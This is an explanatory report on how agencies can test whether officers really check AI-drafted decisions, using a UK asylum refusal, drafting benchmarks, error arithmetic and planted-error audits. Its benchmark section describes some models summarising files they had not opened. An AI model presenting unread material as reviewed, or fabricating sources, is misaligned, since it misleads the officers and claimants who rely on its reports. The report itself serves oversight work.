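# Drafting errors and rubber-stamping: how to evaluate human review of AI-drafted administrative decisions

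## What happens when an officer signs a decision that a machine drafted?

Public authorities decide very large numbers of individual cases about who gets a benefit, a licence, a visa or refugee status. Traditionally, an official reads the file, applies the rules, writes out the reasons and signs. Many authorities now give parts of that work to large language models, which are AI systems that generate text. A model may summarise a long interview, look up policy or write the whole decision letter. Its text is a draft that must be checked by an officer, the public official who signs the decision and answers for it. When people ask whether machines are deciding cases, authorities usually point to this check. Whether the check works has to be tested, and the paperwork from an ordinary case provides little evidence either way.

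A British asylum case that came to public attention in July 2026 shows why. A Moroccan woman had fled to the UK with her child after, by her account, a forced child marriage, rape and years of abuse. She feared that her husband, whom she described as a powerful convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, refused her claim in a letter that relied on a Country Policy and Information Note (CPIN) dated July 2021, which supposedly showed that Morocco protected women in her position well enough for her to go back. When the case reached the Upper Tribunal, which hears second-level immigration appeals, nobody could find the note, according to The Law Platform, a legal news site summarising a report in the Guardian.

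The judge found no public record of the note, and the Home Office's own country policy team could not confirm that it existed. The judge concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed". The judge suspected, but did not find, that AI was responsible. The references to the note "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", which raised the possibility of a hallucination, meaning false but plausible material made up by a model. If so, the judge wrote, it was "an extremely serious failing". The judge also said that using a document that never existed was like using "bogus evidence" and was a serious procedural irregularity, whoever or whatever had produced the reference.

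The Home Office first directed inquirers to an archive that did not hold the note. It later produced a different document, an unpublished internal Country Information Note that it had not disclosed in the proceedings. The officials who wrote it had recorded widespread child marriage and the absence of an explicit crime of marital rape, and had not concluded that Morocco was generally safe for women facing domestic violence or forced marriage. The delay matters because the Upper Tribunal has held, in an Iraqi man's appeal, that the Home Secretary must draw attention to unpublished government documents that she knows or ought to know undermine her case.

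A Home Office spokesperson did not directly address the judge's remarks about AI, but said that the government was restoring order to the asylum system by removing more people with no right to stay, and that it assessed every application individually on the latest evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the department gave WIRED a more general answer about its AI tools in October, saying that trained caseworkers (its name for officers) make the decisions and the tools only help them find their way through interview records and policy. The woman's appeal was still under way when the July reports appeared.

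The barrister Matthew Lee collects British cases of false citations in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Lee warns readers to distinguish between judicial findings, admissions, allegations and possibilities raised by a court. Under these categories, the missing note is a finding and the use of AI is a possibility raised by a court. Almost two-thirds of Lee's entries concern people or companies who argued their own cases. An opponent in litigation has a strong reason to check citations, but only the office itself can check them before a refusal letter goes out.

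### Two failures in one letter

A false reference got into the letter, and nobody removed it before the letter went out. These two failures need separate explanations.

The reference could have got into the letter in several ways. A model may have invented the note while writing the letter or answering a question about policy. Or the officer may have found it in an AI-written answer in an ordinary web search, without realising that a model had written it. One of the two matters in the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) concerned an immigration adviser who had cited a fictitious case. The adviser first denied using AI but, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability*, later accepted that Google's AI-assisted search might have produced the case. It is also possible that an officer wrote the Moroccan letter without AI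 and gave the internal note the wrong title. That would explain the title but not the Home Office's conclusion, which the internal note does not support. The information made public so far does not show which of these happened.

Whichever it was, someone could have caught the reference with a few minutes of searching. According to the Home Office's *Country Policy and Information Notes* (2026), a dedicated team researches and drafts each note, reviewers inside and outside the department read it, and a senior official signs it off. The department then publishes it on GOV.UK and its own intranet. Old versions stay on the intranet and on ecoi.net, a public website for information about countries of origin.

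However, the team updates most notes about every two years and withdraws some without replacing them. An officer who couldn't find a 2021 note on GOV.UK might reasonably have assumed it was in the archive, where the Home Office itself first told people to look. Perhaps nobody checked for the note, or perhaps somebody did and made that assumption.

Evaluators can examine an officer's failure to catch a false reference even when its origin is unclear. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reported a Canadian Federal Court case in which an adjudicator had issued a decision that rested on such a reference. The judge held that the error undermined the decision.

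The two failures also have different remedies. A search tool that can only return links to existing documents would stop many phantom notes from entering a letter, but it would not make an officer open the document and check whether it supports the sentence.

### From the file to the appeal

Offices differ in detail, but a case normally passes through seven stages, and each leaves a different kind of trace.

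The process starts with the file, which contains the application, the interview transcript, the supporting evidence and any earlier decisions. A document may be missing, an interpreter may have mistranslated an answer, or a clerk may have filed another person's papers. An officer who works only from the file cannot easily fix these problems later. This stage is well recorded because the documents themselves are the record. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that asylum claimants may also correct their interview transcripts.

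The next step is the AI summary or policy search. The Home Office has one tool that summarises interviews and another that answers questions about country policy. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* warns that because both tools generate new text instead of retrieving existing text, they can filter, reframe or omit facts that bear on the decision. A summary may omit the threat that made the claimant flee. A policy answer may apply a real conclusion to the wrong country or cite a note that does not exist.

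If an office logs the request, the model version and the answer, an investigator can reconstruct most of what happened. Outsiders can rarely do this. The Home Office has refused to release the prompts, which are the standing instructions that govern its tools. Illingworth notes that claimants do not see the summary either, so the people most likely to notice a missing fact cannot point it out.

Next, either a model writes the draft letter or an officer assembles it from a template, pasted policy text and a few new paragraphs. The draft can repeat wrong facts from the summary and introduce new errors, such as the wrong legal test or a paragraph of reasons that belongs to a different claim. The office normally keeps the final version. Unless the system also stores the machine's unedited text, a later reader cannot tell which sentences the officer wrote.

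Lawyers have the same trouble with their own documents. In the second matter Gatehouse Chambers describe, a senior solicitor signed the claim form, but the grounds carried only the firm's name and contained several inaccurate authorities. A judge had to order the firm to identify the author, who was a part-time trainee.

Then the officer reviews the draft. Some officers will compare it with the transcript line by line, and others will read it for tone and spelling. An officer may check every sentence and still miss an omission, or may "correct" a sentence that was right. Review is also the least documented stage. A case-management system may record when the officer opened and approved the draft and what they edited, but not what they read.

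When an officer signs a letter, the system records a name, a date, usually a version number, and little else. Officers can sign the wrong version or approve a batch of letters together. A signature is evidence that someone took responsibility for the letter, but not that they read the sources. This is separate from the question of when the law treats a signature as a human decision.

For an internal quality check, a second official then re-examines a small selection of finished cases, known as a dip sample, and fills in a marking form. If an office picks 2 cases in every 100 at random, any particular bad letter has a 98% chance of not being checked. A checker who reads the letter without the file may also pass a coherent letter that cites an invented source. If the check happens after the letter has gone out, the claimant already has the wrong decision.

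The last stage is the appeal, where a lawyer with a client to protect looks up the references and a judge gives written reasons, so the record is fuller than at any earlier stage. But this record comes late and covers only some cases. People who were wrongly refused may have no lawyer or may miss the deadline, and those who were wrongly accepted have no reason to complain. Judges also examine the decision itself and seldom how it was drafted. In the Moroccan case, the judge could establish that the note was missing by asking the people who would have written it, but the evidence for the use of AI was the look of the text, which is weak evidence of authorship.

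### Summaries, proposals and reasons

How much an officer has to check depends on what the draft is for. A draft that only summarises evidence leaves the outcome open, but the officer must check that the summary matches the file. Omissions are hard to notice, and the officer can be sure that nothing material is missing only by reading the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Every office that uses summaries therefore has to decide how much of the saved time officers should spend checking them against the file.

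When a draft proposes an outcome ("refuse", "grant six months"), the officer sees an answer before forming one. To test it, the officer has to work out independently what the file supports, which is difficult with the answer already on the screen.

A draft in which the model writes the reasons for a decision needs the most checking, because each factual statement and citation can be false independently of the others. A model told to justify a refusal will generally produce a justification, and it may read just as well when the refusal is wrong, so the officer can't rely on fluency to judge it.

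The Home Office describes its tools as only summarising and searching, but in practice their output can also shape a decision and the reasons given for it. An interview summary that omits the husband's threats pushes the officer towards refusal, even though it contains no recommendation. A policy answer that an officer pastes into a letter becomes part of the reasons. The non-existent CPIN caused harm because it ended up in the reasons, whatever kind of text it first appeared in.

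### The basic terms

In an invented case, a council gives parking permits to people who cannot walk more than 50 metres. One applicant's physiotherapist has written that she can walk 40 metres and has fallen twice this year.

A *drafting error* is a fault in the draft before the officer sees it. If the AI summary wrongly gives the distance as 400 metres, that is a drafting error, and it is material because it could change the result. If the summary has the right figure but the officer mistypes it in the letter, that is not a drafting error.

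The false 400 is also an *error of commission*, which is an untrue statement in the draft. An *error of omission* is a material fact that the draft leaves out, such as the two falls. The officer can find the false figure by looking up each number in the summary, but has to read the physiotherapist's report to find the falls because nothing in the summary points to them.

*Scrutiny* means examining a draft closely enough to notice any material error. Here it means opening the report and comparing the summary with it. *Rubber-stamping* means signing without that examination, for instance after reading only the summary. An officer who does this has rubber-stamped the draft even if the summary is accurate.

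*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. For example, an officer may see the figure 40 in the report but still accept the machine's 400 because "the system must have found a newer assessment". Automation bias is one of several causes of bad review. An officer who doesn't trust the machine but has eighty files to clear by Friday may rubber-stamp just as often.

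*Escalation* means sending a case to a person, or to a more senior person, for closer examination than other cases get. If a second report in the file gave the distance as 200 metres, the officer might send the case to a medical adviser. A computer can also escalate cases, using a rule that picks out files with conflicting evidence.

Rubber-stamping is hard to see because most drafts may well be right. Suppose the permit officer signs 60 drafts in a morning, spending about a minute on each and changing nothing, and 57 of them are correct. The log shows 60 identical lines. The officer got 95% of the decisions right, but would have done so without reading any of the drafts.

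Approval time alone is weak evidence of whether an officer checked a draft. An experienced officer who knows where the distance appears in a physiotherapist's report can open it, confirm the figure and sign within a minute, while a slow approval may only mean that the draft sat open while the officer was at lunch. Checking changes the result only for the three wrong drafts, and the office does not know which those are until someone goes back to the file.

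## What do tests of the drafting model show, and what do they leave out?

Three of the 60 drafts that the permit officer signed in a morning were wrong, and the officer had no way of knowing which. Testing the model on old files, for which experts had already worked out the answers, would at least have shown how many wrong drafts to expect. Researchers call a standard set of such tasks, with a fixed way of marking them, a benchmark. The figure an office most needs from a benchmark is the draft error rate (*e*), the share of drafts that contain a material error before an officer sees them.

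To build a benchmark, someone writes a task ("summarise this applicant's medical evidence") and attaches the source file. An expert writes a reference answer from the same file. A marking scheme lists what a good draft must contain, and a person or another AI model scores each draft against the scheme and the reference answer. Any of these parts can be faulty. The test file may be tidier than real ones, the expert may have made a mistake, and a letter with the wrong facts in it can get a decent mark if the scheme rewards clear prose.

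### A test on environmental reports

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their proposed actions, often in a long document called an environmental impact statement. These statements don't decide individual claims as asylum decisions do, but the drafting is similar because the writer has to carry facts from technical sources into an official text that may be challenged in court. For *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and OpenAI turned sections of 22 published statements into 102 drafting tasks.

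Nineteen specialists who had written such statements before prepared the instructions and marking schemes. Tasks came with an average of six source documents, and the published section served as the reference answer. One task is to write five paragraphs on land use and visual resources at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its marking criteria include whether the draft gives the right acreage for a particular technical area and mentions lights at night. Markers score each criterion from 1 to 5, where 4 means mostly correct with minor omissions or unclear points.

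The researchers tested three coding agents, programs that let a model open files, search and use tools over many steps. They also tested the same models in simpler set-ups that gave them only retrieved passages. Each system wrote five drafts per task, and three AI models marked every draft five times. Claude Code averaged 3.75, Codex CLI 3.27 and Gemini CLI 2.90, while the simpler set-ups scored between 2.2 and 2.4.

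The scores for each criterion are more useful to an office than these totals. In the simpler set-up, GPT-5 scored 4.11 for clarity and 1.90 for accuracy. Claude Code scored 4.54 for clarity and 3.47 for accuracy. The less accurate drafts were almost as clear as the more accurate ones, so an officer who read them only for tone would have had trouble telling them apart.

For 25 of the tasks, specialists also marked drafts without knowing which agent had written them. The AI markers' scores differed from the specialists' by an average of 0.54 to 0.86 points, depending on the marker and the agent. The specialists and all three AI markers ranked Claude Code first. The specialists ranked Gemini CLI second, at 3.43 against 3.19 for Codex CLI, but all three AI markers ranked Codex CLI above Gemini CLI. With only 25 tasks, the gap in the specialists' scores could be noise, but an agency that relied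 on the AI markers to choose between the two might have bought the one its own experts rated lower.

The specialists' scores probably also overstate the agents' performance. To save time, the specialists marked only the one of each agent's five drafts that the AI markers had rated best, whereas an officer normally gets the model's first draft.

Some of the published sections had missing citations or outdated rules, and the AI markers tended to mark a draft down when it included newer information from the web. The agents did no worse, and often did better, on the sections that specialists had rated as the most work for a human writer. An officer who saves careful checking for the files that look hard may therefore be checking the wrong ones.

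None of these scores estimates *e*. An average of 3.47 for accuracy could come from many slightly flawed drafts or from a mixture of perfect and useless ones. To estimate *e*, a marker has to record whether each draft contains an error that could change the outcome.

### Fluent drafts and generous markers

The gap between writing quality and legal quality was much wider in an experiment with a Polish entrance exam. Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam under the same time limits as human candidates, with access to a database of law and past rulings. The official examiners and GPT-4o both marked the results, and GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct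 legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

| Model | Examiners' mark | AI marker's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

Most of the disagreement was about substance. For the use of legal provisions, the examiners gave every model 0 out of 30, while the AI marker gave every model 28. At first glance even the examiners had thought the judgments looked valid, but they found citations of articles that do not exist and noted that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that the case did not raise.

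GPT-4.1 had done far better on a narrower task. Across 101 cases, it correctly answered 98.6% of yes-or-no questions about formalities, such as whether the person appealing had sent the public body a copy of the appeal. An office that saw only this result might have concluded that the model was ready to write judgments.

Each model wrote one answer to one case, so the marks are rough. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so we can't infer from 37 out of 100 what a current model would score. The environmental test gives some idea of the change, because it ran Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a successor to Claude 4 Sonnet. Specialists gave the drafts 4.10 out of 5 and in several cases thought them as good as the published text or better. That test involved a different kind of writing, so it doesn't show that the newer model would pass the Polish exam.

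The AI markers in the environmental test were also newer than GPT-4o, and their marks were much closer to the experts' marks. An office can reasonably use an AI marker on thousands of test drafts if its own experts mark a sample of the same drafts and the two sets of marks agree.

### How few tests resemble government work

An agency will find few ready-made tests. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used research on public administration to list requirements for a benchmark. It should test a process whose steps depend on one another, such as writing a summary and then a letter based on it. Its tasks should be realistic and drawn from the work of public bodies, and it should report what the system costs to run and whether the system treats different groups fairly.

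The researchers collected about 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. They labelled 54 by hand, used those labels to refine the instructions for an AI model, and had the model screen the rest. No benchmark met every requirement. Only eight were both process-based and specific to the public sector, and those dealt with courts, climate finance, logistics and security. More than three-quarters of the papers reported neither cost nor fairness, and only one reported both. Without a fairness measure, an office can't tell whether a low average error rate hides a high one for some groups, such as applicants who gave evidence through an interpreter.

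The AI labeller was sometimes unreliable. It classed 27.3% of papers as process-based, while human labellers classed 8.8% that way. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this leniency makes the main finding safer, because the labeller was more likely to pass a bad benchmark than to fail a good one. That holds for the process requirement, but the labeller was stricter than the humans about what counts as public-sector work (15.2% against 23.5%), so eight may be an undercount. The search was also limited to benchmarks of agents, and simpler tests exist, such as a 770-question set on food benefits.

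*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten models in a setting closer to an office, with four folders of invented records for a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a waterway monitoring programme. Each folder contained unfinished business, such as a review awaiting a decision or a gap in the data, and the right way to deal with it could be checked in the files. There were 2,400 runs in total. Most of the instructions were vague ("Do what you want."), but one asked for a short summary of the files.

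Under the vague instructions, the models opened the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7%. When asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but opened the records in only half, so some models summarised files they had not read.

The researchers ran another 600 trials with an instruction that a busy manager might give: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." This instruction made little difference. The nine models that also took part in the main experiment named at least one unfinished task in 59% of these trials and worked on one in 3.1% of them.

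With vague instructions, 1.4% of runs produced a document that contradicted the records, but most runs produced no document at all. Among the runs that produced something specific enough to check, roughly one in eight contained a false claim, and nearly all of these came from Claude Sonnet 4. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, took part only in the later trials, where it worked on unfinished business in 87% of its runs and contradicted the records in 35%. No other model in those trials contradicted the records, but none did nearly as much work. A single wrong figure counted as a contradiction, so a model that writes long reports has more chances to make one.

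Staff have to deal with whatever the model leaves undone or gets wrong. If it does nothing, someone has to notice. An officer waiting for a refusal letter will soon notice that it is missing, but a missing warning about an overdue review is easier to overlook because nobody is waiting for it. If the model responds with a request for clearer instructions, as it did in about a third of the vaguely instructed runs, someone has to write out the task they had meant to delegate. If it gets a budget figure wrong, a member of staff has to go back to the files to find the mistake.

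These rates should not be applied to a current system in a real office. Most of the models were small or already old. They also could not ask users questions, so the researchers recorded some would-be questions as inaction.

### Why missing facts get past reviewers

A wrong budget figure is easier to find than a missing fact, as the permit case showed. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) argues that reviewing a draft cannot reveal what it leaves out, even in principle.

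An officer who knows the type of case will notice that a letter about a disability claim mentions no medical evidence, and a checklist can cover whatever every file of that type should contain. But a checklist won't help with facts specific to one person, such as two falls this year or a threat from a husband, and those facts often decide the case.

Benchmark markers don't have this problem. An expert has already read the file and listed what belongs in the draft, so the marker only has to check whether each item is there. Markers can therefore count omissions with fairly little work, which is a good reason to test for them before deployment and report them separately.

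Many benchmarks don't report false statements and omissions separately. In the environmental test, a wrong acreage and a missing one both lower the same accuracy score. If two models each get 90% of drafts right, one may fail by inventing sources and the other by leaving out evidence. The second will cause far more trouble for an office that relies on review.

Legal research vendors had advertised products that drew on trusted databases as hallucination-free. Reynolds (2026) reports in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that when independent researchers tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers on more than 60%. A buyer who worried only about invented citations would have overlooked the incomplete answers, which were more common.

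### Multiplying a model score by a review rate

Suppose a supplier reports that 5% of its model's drafts are wrong, and a manager assumes that officers catch 80% of wrong drafts. It is tempting to conclude that 1% of signed decisions will be wrong. The full sum is

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

where *c* is the catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that officers notice and put right, and *s* is the spoil rate, the share of correct drafts that they change into wrong decisions. The manager has left out *s*. The more serious mistake is to treat *c* as a fixed property of the officers, when it also depends on the drafts they are given.

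Reynolds describes two ways such a calculation fails. In the simpler one, the two figures measure different things. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its research memos. If the tool fails to retrieve a controlling case for one memo in five, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the finished memos are still defective because of an error neither study looked for.

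The other failure can occur even when both studies use the same drafts and the same definition of an error. Let B be a model's benchmark result, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the decision after review. To predict the final outcome from the benchmark result, one needs

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

with the sum taken over every possible state d of the draft. In words, take each state a draft can be in, multiply its probability for this model by the probability of the final outcome given that state and this model, and add up the results. A study of review usually supplies only P(Z | D), an average over drafts from all the models in it. One can safely substitute that average only if, once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark result gives no further information about whether review will succeed. Reynolds points out that this may well be false, because better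 models may make errors that are more fluent or that consist mostly of omissions.

In a hypothetical example, an office replaces its drafting model with a newer one that makes half as many errors. Officers catch 90% of false statements and 20% of omissions. Each wrong draft has one error, and officers never introduce errors into correct drafts.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
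| Drafts with a false statement | 80 | 10 |
| Drafts with an omission | 20 | 40 |
| All wrong drafts | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts that officers catch | 76 | 17 |
| Wrong decisions signed | 24 | 33 |

The newer model is twice as good on the benchmark, but the office now signs more wrong decisions. Although the officers are as careful as before, their overall catch rate has fallen from 76% to 34%. A manager who assumed the catch rate was still 76% would have expected 12 wrong decisions per 1,000.

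One reply is that "wrong draft" was too crude a category, and that the office should do the calculation separately for each type of error and add the results. Reynolds accepts this correction, which gives exactly the right answer with these numbers. But it works only if the people who ran the benchmark recorded each type of error separately, and it doesn't help if officers are also more likely to believe false statements from the better model.

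Tests of the drafting model also leave out workload. A faster model may lead a manager to give each officer 60 drafts a day instead of 20, which in a seven-hour day cuts the time for each draft from 21 minutes to 7. A catch rate measured in a trial at the slower pace would then no longer apply.

The tests don't measure drafting and review together. Reynolds argues that to do this, an organisation has to score the same outputs before and after review, separately for each kind of request. The organisation could also sample its finished decisions and measure the final error rate directly. That would support a decision about this workflow without relying on the benchmark, but it would not show whether a wrong decision began with the draft or with the officer.

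### What a benchmark can settle

The draft error rate, *e*, still matters. If 1% of drafts are wrong and officers don't spoil correct ones, no more than 1% of signed decisions can be wrong, even if nobody reads the drafts. If 20% of drafts are wrong, officers have to catch 19 out of every 20 errors to reach the same level. By testing the model on its own kind of file and marking the drafts for material errors, the office can find out which of these situations it is in before any claimant is affected. It can also rerun the same files whenever the supplier changes the model.

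Testing one model on one scenario takes about $3 and two hours of computing, according to Kozachek and Srivastava, although building a scenario from real records takes staff time and raises privacy problems. Their test helped a European university choose an assistant for advising applicants. Data protection rules had limited the choice to European models such as Apertus-8B and Mistral-Small-2603, and the university could not separate those two with a compliance checklist. In the test, Apertus-8B wrote only generic filler in 51.7% of its runs with vague instructions, whereas Mistral-Small-2603 wrote no filler and never contradicted the records. The university deployed Mistral-Small-2603.

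The test gave good grounds for rejecting Apertus-8B. It gave weaker grounds for choosing the winner, Mistral-Small-2603, which produced something in only 3.3% of runs (about 6 out of 180) under the vague instructions and so had few chances to make errors. An office that wanted it to draft letters would first need to have it write a few hundred and grade them.

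## How can an agency tell whether officers check the drafts they sign?

Once an office has graded a few hundred drafts, it knows roughly how often its model is wrong. Finding out whether officers check the drafts is harder, because careful and careless approvals look the same in the log. Most systems already record passive signals such as approvals, edits and review times. An office can use these to identify someone who plainly did not check a draft, but not to confirm that anyone did.

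### What the logs can and cannot show

The simplest signal is the approval rate, the share of drafts that officers sign unchanged. Suppose two offices both report an approval rate of 98%, and no officer in either office makes a good draft worse.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Good model, full checking | Poor model, little checking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts that officers correct | 20 | 20 |
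| Drafts signed unchanged | 980 | 980 |
| Wrong decisions signed | 0 | 80 |

In the first office, *e* is 2% and officers catch every error. In the second, *e* is 10% and officers catch one error in five, so 8% of decisions are wrong. The approval rate is still useful for comparing officers. If an office allocates cases at random and one officer has changed nothing in six months while colleagues change 5% of their drafts, somebody should look at that officer's files. But an officer who knows that managers distrust a perfect approval rate can avoid suspicion by occasionally sending back a draft for a trivial correction.

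A second signal is how much of the text officers change. Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that turns body-camera audio into a draft police report. Police reports differ from decisions on benefit claims, but the person who signs either one has to check a machine's text. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, a department can require police officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words before they submit a report. Moving or deleting words counts as a change, so an officer in a hurry could meet the quota by swapping two paragraphs.

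The quota can also force careful officers to make unnecessary edits. Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* describes a demonstration in Arvada, Colorado, in which a woman reporting a stolen car said she had left a vape pen in it. Draft One wrote "bank pen" and misspelt her surname. The officer caught both mistakes, and correcting them takes only two words. A 10% rule would have required him to rewrite sentences that were already correct, and each rewrite could have introduced an error.

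It is more useful to record whether edits changed a fact, a source, the outcome or only the style. To do this, the agency has to keep the AI's original draft. The digital rights group EFF (2025) found that Axon's Draft One discarded its first draft when the user closed the window. An Axon product manager had said that the company designed it this way to spare customers "disclosure headaches". Axon's guide now lists a report that gives access to the original drafts, and Axon (2025) describes a project that compares them with the reports police officers finally submit. Even a perfect comparison would miss the errors that nobody noticed.

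Review time is mainly useful for identifying drafts that officers signed too quickly to have read in full. A 1,500-word letter takes about six minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an officer who signs one after 20 seconds has not read all of it. Long review times are much weaker evidence of checking, and officers can wait out any minimum that managers set. Slowing people down also does not reliably make them notice more. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that in laboratory searches, making people wait before they could answer did not stop them from missing rare targets more often than common ones.

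The log may also show which source documents the officer opened. An officer who never opened the physiotherapist's report, and had no other copy, cannot have compared the summary with it. But people can look directly at something and miss it. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched screens of 24 letters for a T or an O while a camera tracked their eyes. In ordinary conditions they missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at about 18% of the targets, and they looked at another 14% without reporting them. An officer could likewise look at the right page of a medical report and miss the relevant detail, or simply click through every document so that the log shows it was opened.

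Before an agency measures how often officers open the sources, it should check that they can open them. In Draft One, users with a newly created role can generate drafts from a recording's transcript but cannot, by default, play the recording.

Finally, officers may have to give a reason when they override a draft. Experts can check these reasons against the file, which makes them the most informative of the five signals. They show what kinds of error officers notice and whether the corrections are right, but they give no information about wrong drafts that officers accepted. If overriding a draft requires filling in a form while approving it takes one click, the form discourages objections, and officers who do object will learn which menu option is quickest.

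Logs are most useful for detecting attempts to work around a safeguard. Draft One's audit trail records the type of incident entered with each request, so a supervisor can see when a police officer requested a draft, was refused because the department had barred that type of incident, then changed the type and tried again.

### Planting errors on purpose

To learn how many errors officers miss, an office needs drafts with known errors, which it can create by planting the errors itself. Testing officers on these drafts provides the kind of evidence that Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and risk management, asks for in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. Hopkins would send back any risk assessment that offered "human review" as a safeguard without evidence that reviewers catch realistic failures under the conditions in which they work.

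The office first collects errors that its own model has made, using benchmark tests, corrected drafts and appeals. It needs both misstatements and omissions. In the parking permit draft, one seeded error might change 40 metres to 400, and another might delete the sentence about the two falls. An expert confirms that each seeded error is material and that an officer could find it by checking the file.

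Next, a computer picks drafts at random, so that planted errors reach every officer at all times of the day and week. An expert should already have checked each chosen draft. Otherwise the officer may correct a real error and miss the planted one, which makes the result hard to score. The office keeps a copy of the draft without the planted error.

The officer then reviews the draft as usual, and the system records whether the officer corrected the planted error before signing. The office has to decide beforehand what counts as detecting the error. Sending the case to a medical adviser because the distance looks odd probably counts, but rewriting the closing paragraph does not.

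In the last step, the system blocks the letter before it goes out, shows the officer the planted error and returns the clean draft for a proper decision. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had corrected an AI draft containing fabricated cases, but that the uncorrected version was filed anyway. The same mix-up in an office that plants errors could send a claimant a refusal that the office itself had falsified, so seeded letters need a technical lock. The office can avoid the danger altogether by planting errors in copies of closed cases and mixing them into the queue, as long as officers can't recognise them by their dates.

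### How much thirty seeds can show

Suppose the officers of an office catch 18 of 30 seeded errors. The catch rate is 60%, but a sample of 30 leaves a lot to chance. The Wilson interval is a standard way of giving the range of true rates that fit such a count, and at 95% confidence it runs here from about 42% to 75%. To narrow the margin to 5 points either way, the office needs about

*n* = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 370 seeds.

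The agency needs to plant more errors if a few officers account for most of the misses, because it learns less from several planted errors seen by the same officer than from the same number spread across many officers.

Thirty seeds are still enough to distinguish the two offices with 98% approval, because officers in the first would catch all 30 and officers in the second about six. Thirty can also reveal a large gap between kinds of error. If the 18 errors caught consist of 14 out of 15 false statements and 4 out of 15 omissions, the intervals are 70% to 99% and 11% to 52%. These do not overlap, so the office has a problem with omissions that its overall rate of 60% does not show.

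A catch rate also makes the approval rate more useful. If officers correct 2% of ordinary drafts and catch 60% of errors, about 3.3% of drafts must have been wrong (2 ÷ 0.6), and about 1.3% of decisions are still wrong after review. Across the full interval for the catch rate, that last figure ranges from 0.7% to 2.7%. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones and that every correction was right.

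### False guns in real luggage

Airports have used a form of seeding called threat image projection for a quarter of a century. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that American checkpoints would soon show baggage screeners fictional images of guns and other weapons at random and record their responses. In the UK, the technique is a regulated part of cabin-baggage screening, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company has supported the British scheme for more than 20 years.

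*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, gives the best account of how well threat image projection measures screeners' performance. They analysed about 1.2 million false images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a weapon to the X-ray image of 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected something pressed a button and learned at once whether the system had added the item. If it had, the screener had to examine the bag's image again without it.

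Buser and colleagues asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. Testing experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took 214 images on average.

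The researchers also compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the false images also did better on the real items. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score, the odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the false images. An office should likewise expect its officers to catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones.

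One reason is that some of the images look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested screeners on images from an international airport, and about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Screeners may also have learned to recognize the images. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years to around 90%, but the data could not show whether screeners had improved or the images had become familiar. Scores this high also made it harder to tell screeners apart. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when this happens.

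An agency also has to collect the results. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that airports had not been sending all of their results to the national database, although the rules required it. Some of the software was incompatible, and results did not always upload automatically.

### Squirrels in police reports

Draft One has a setting that departments can switch on to plant absurd sentences in each AI-written draft. Officers must remove these sentences before they can copy the text or submit the report. One example in the guide is about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels.

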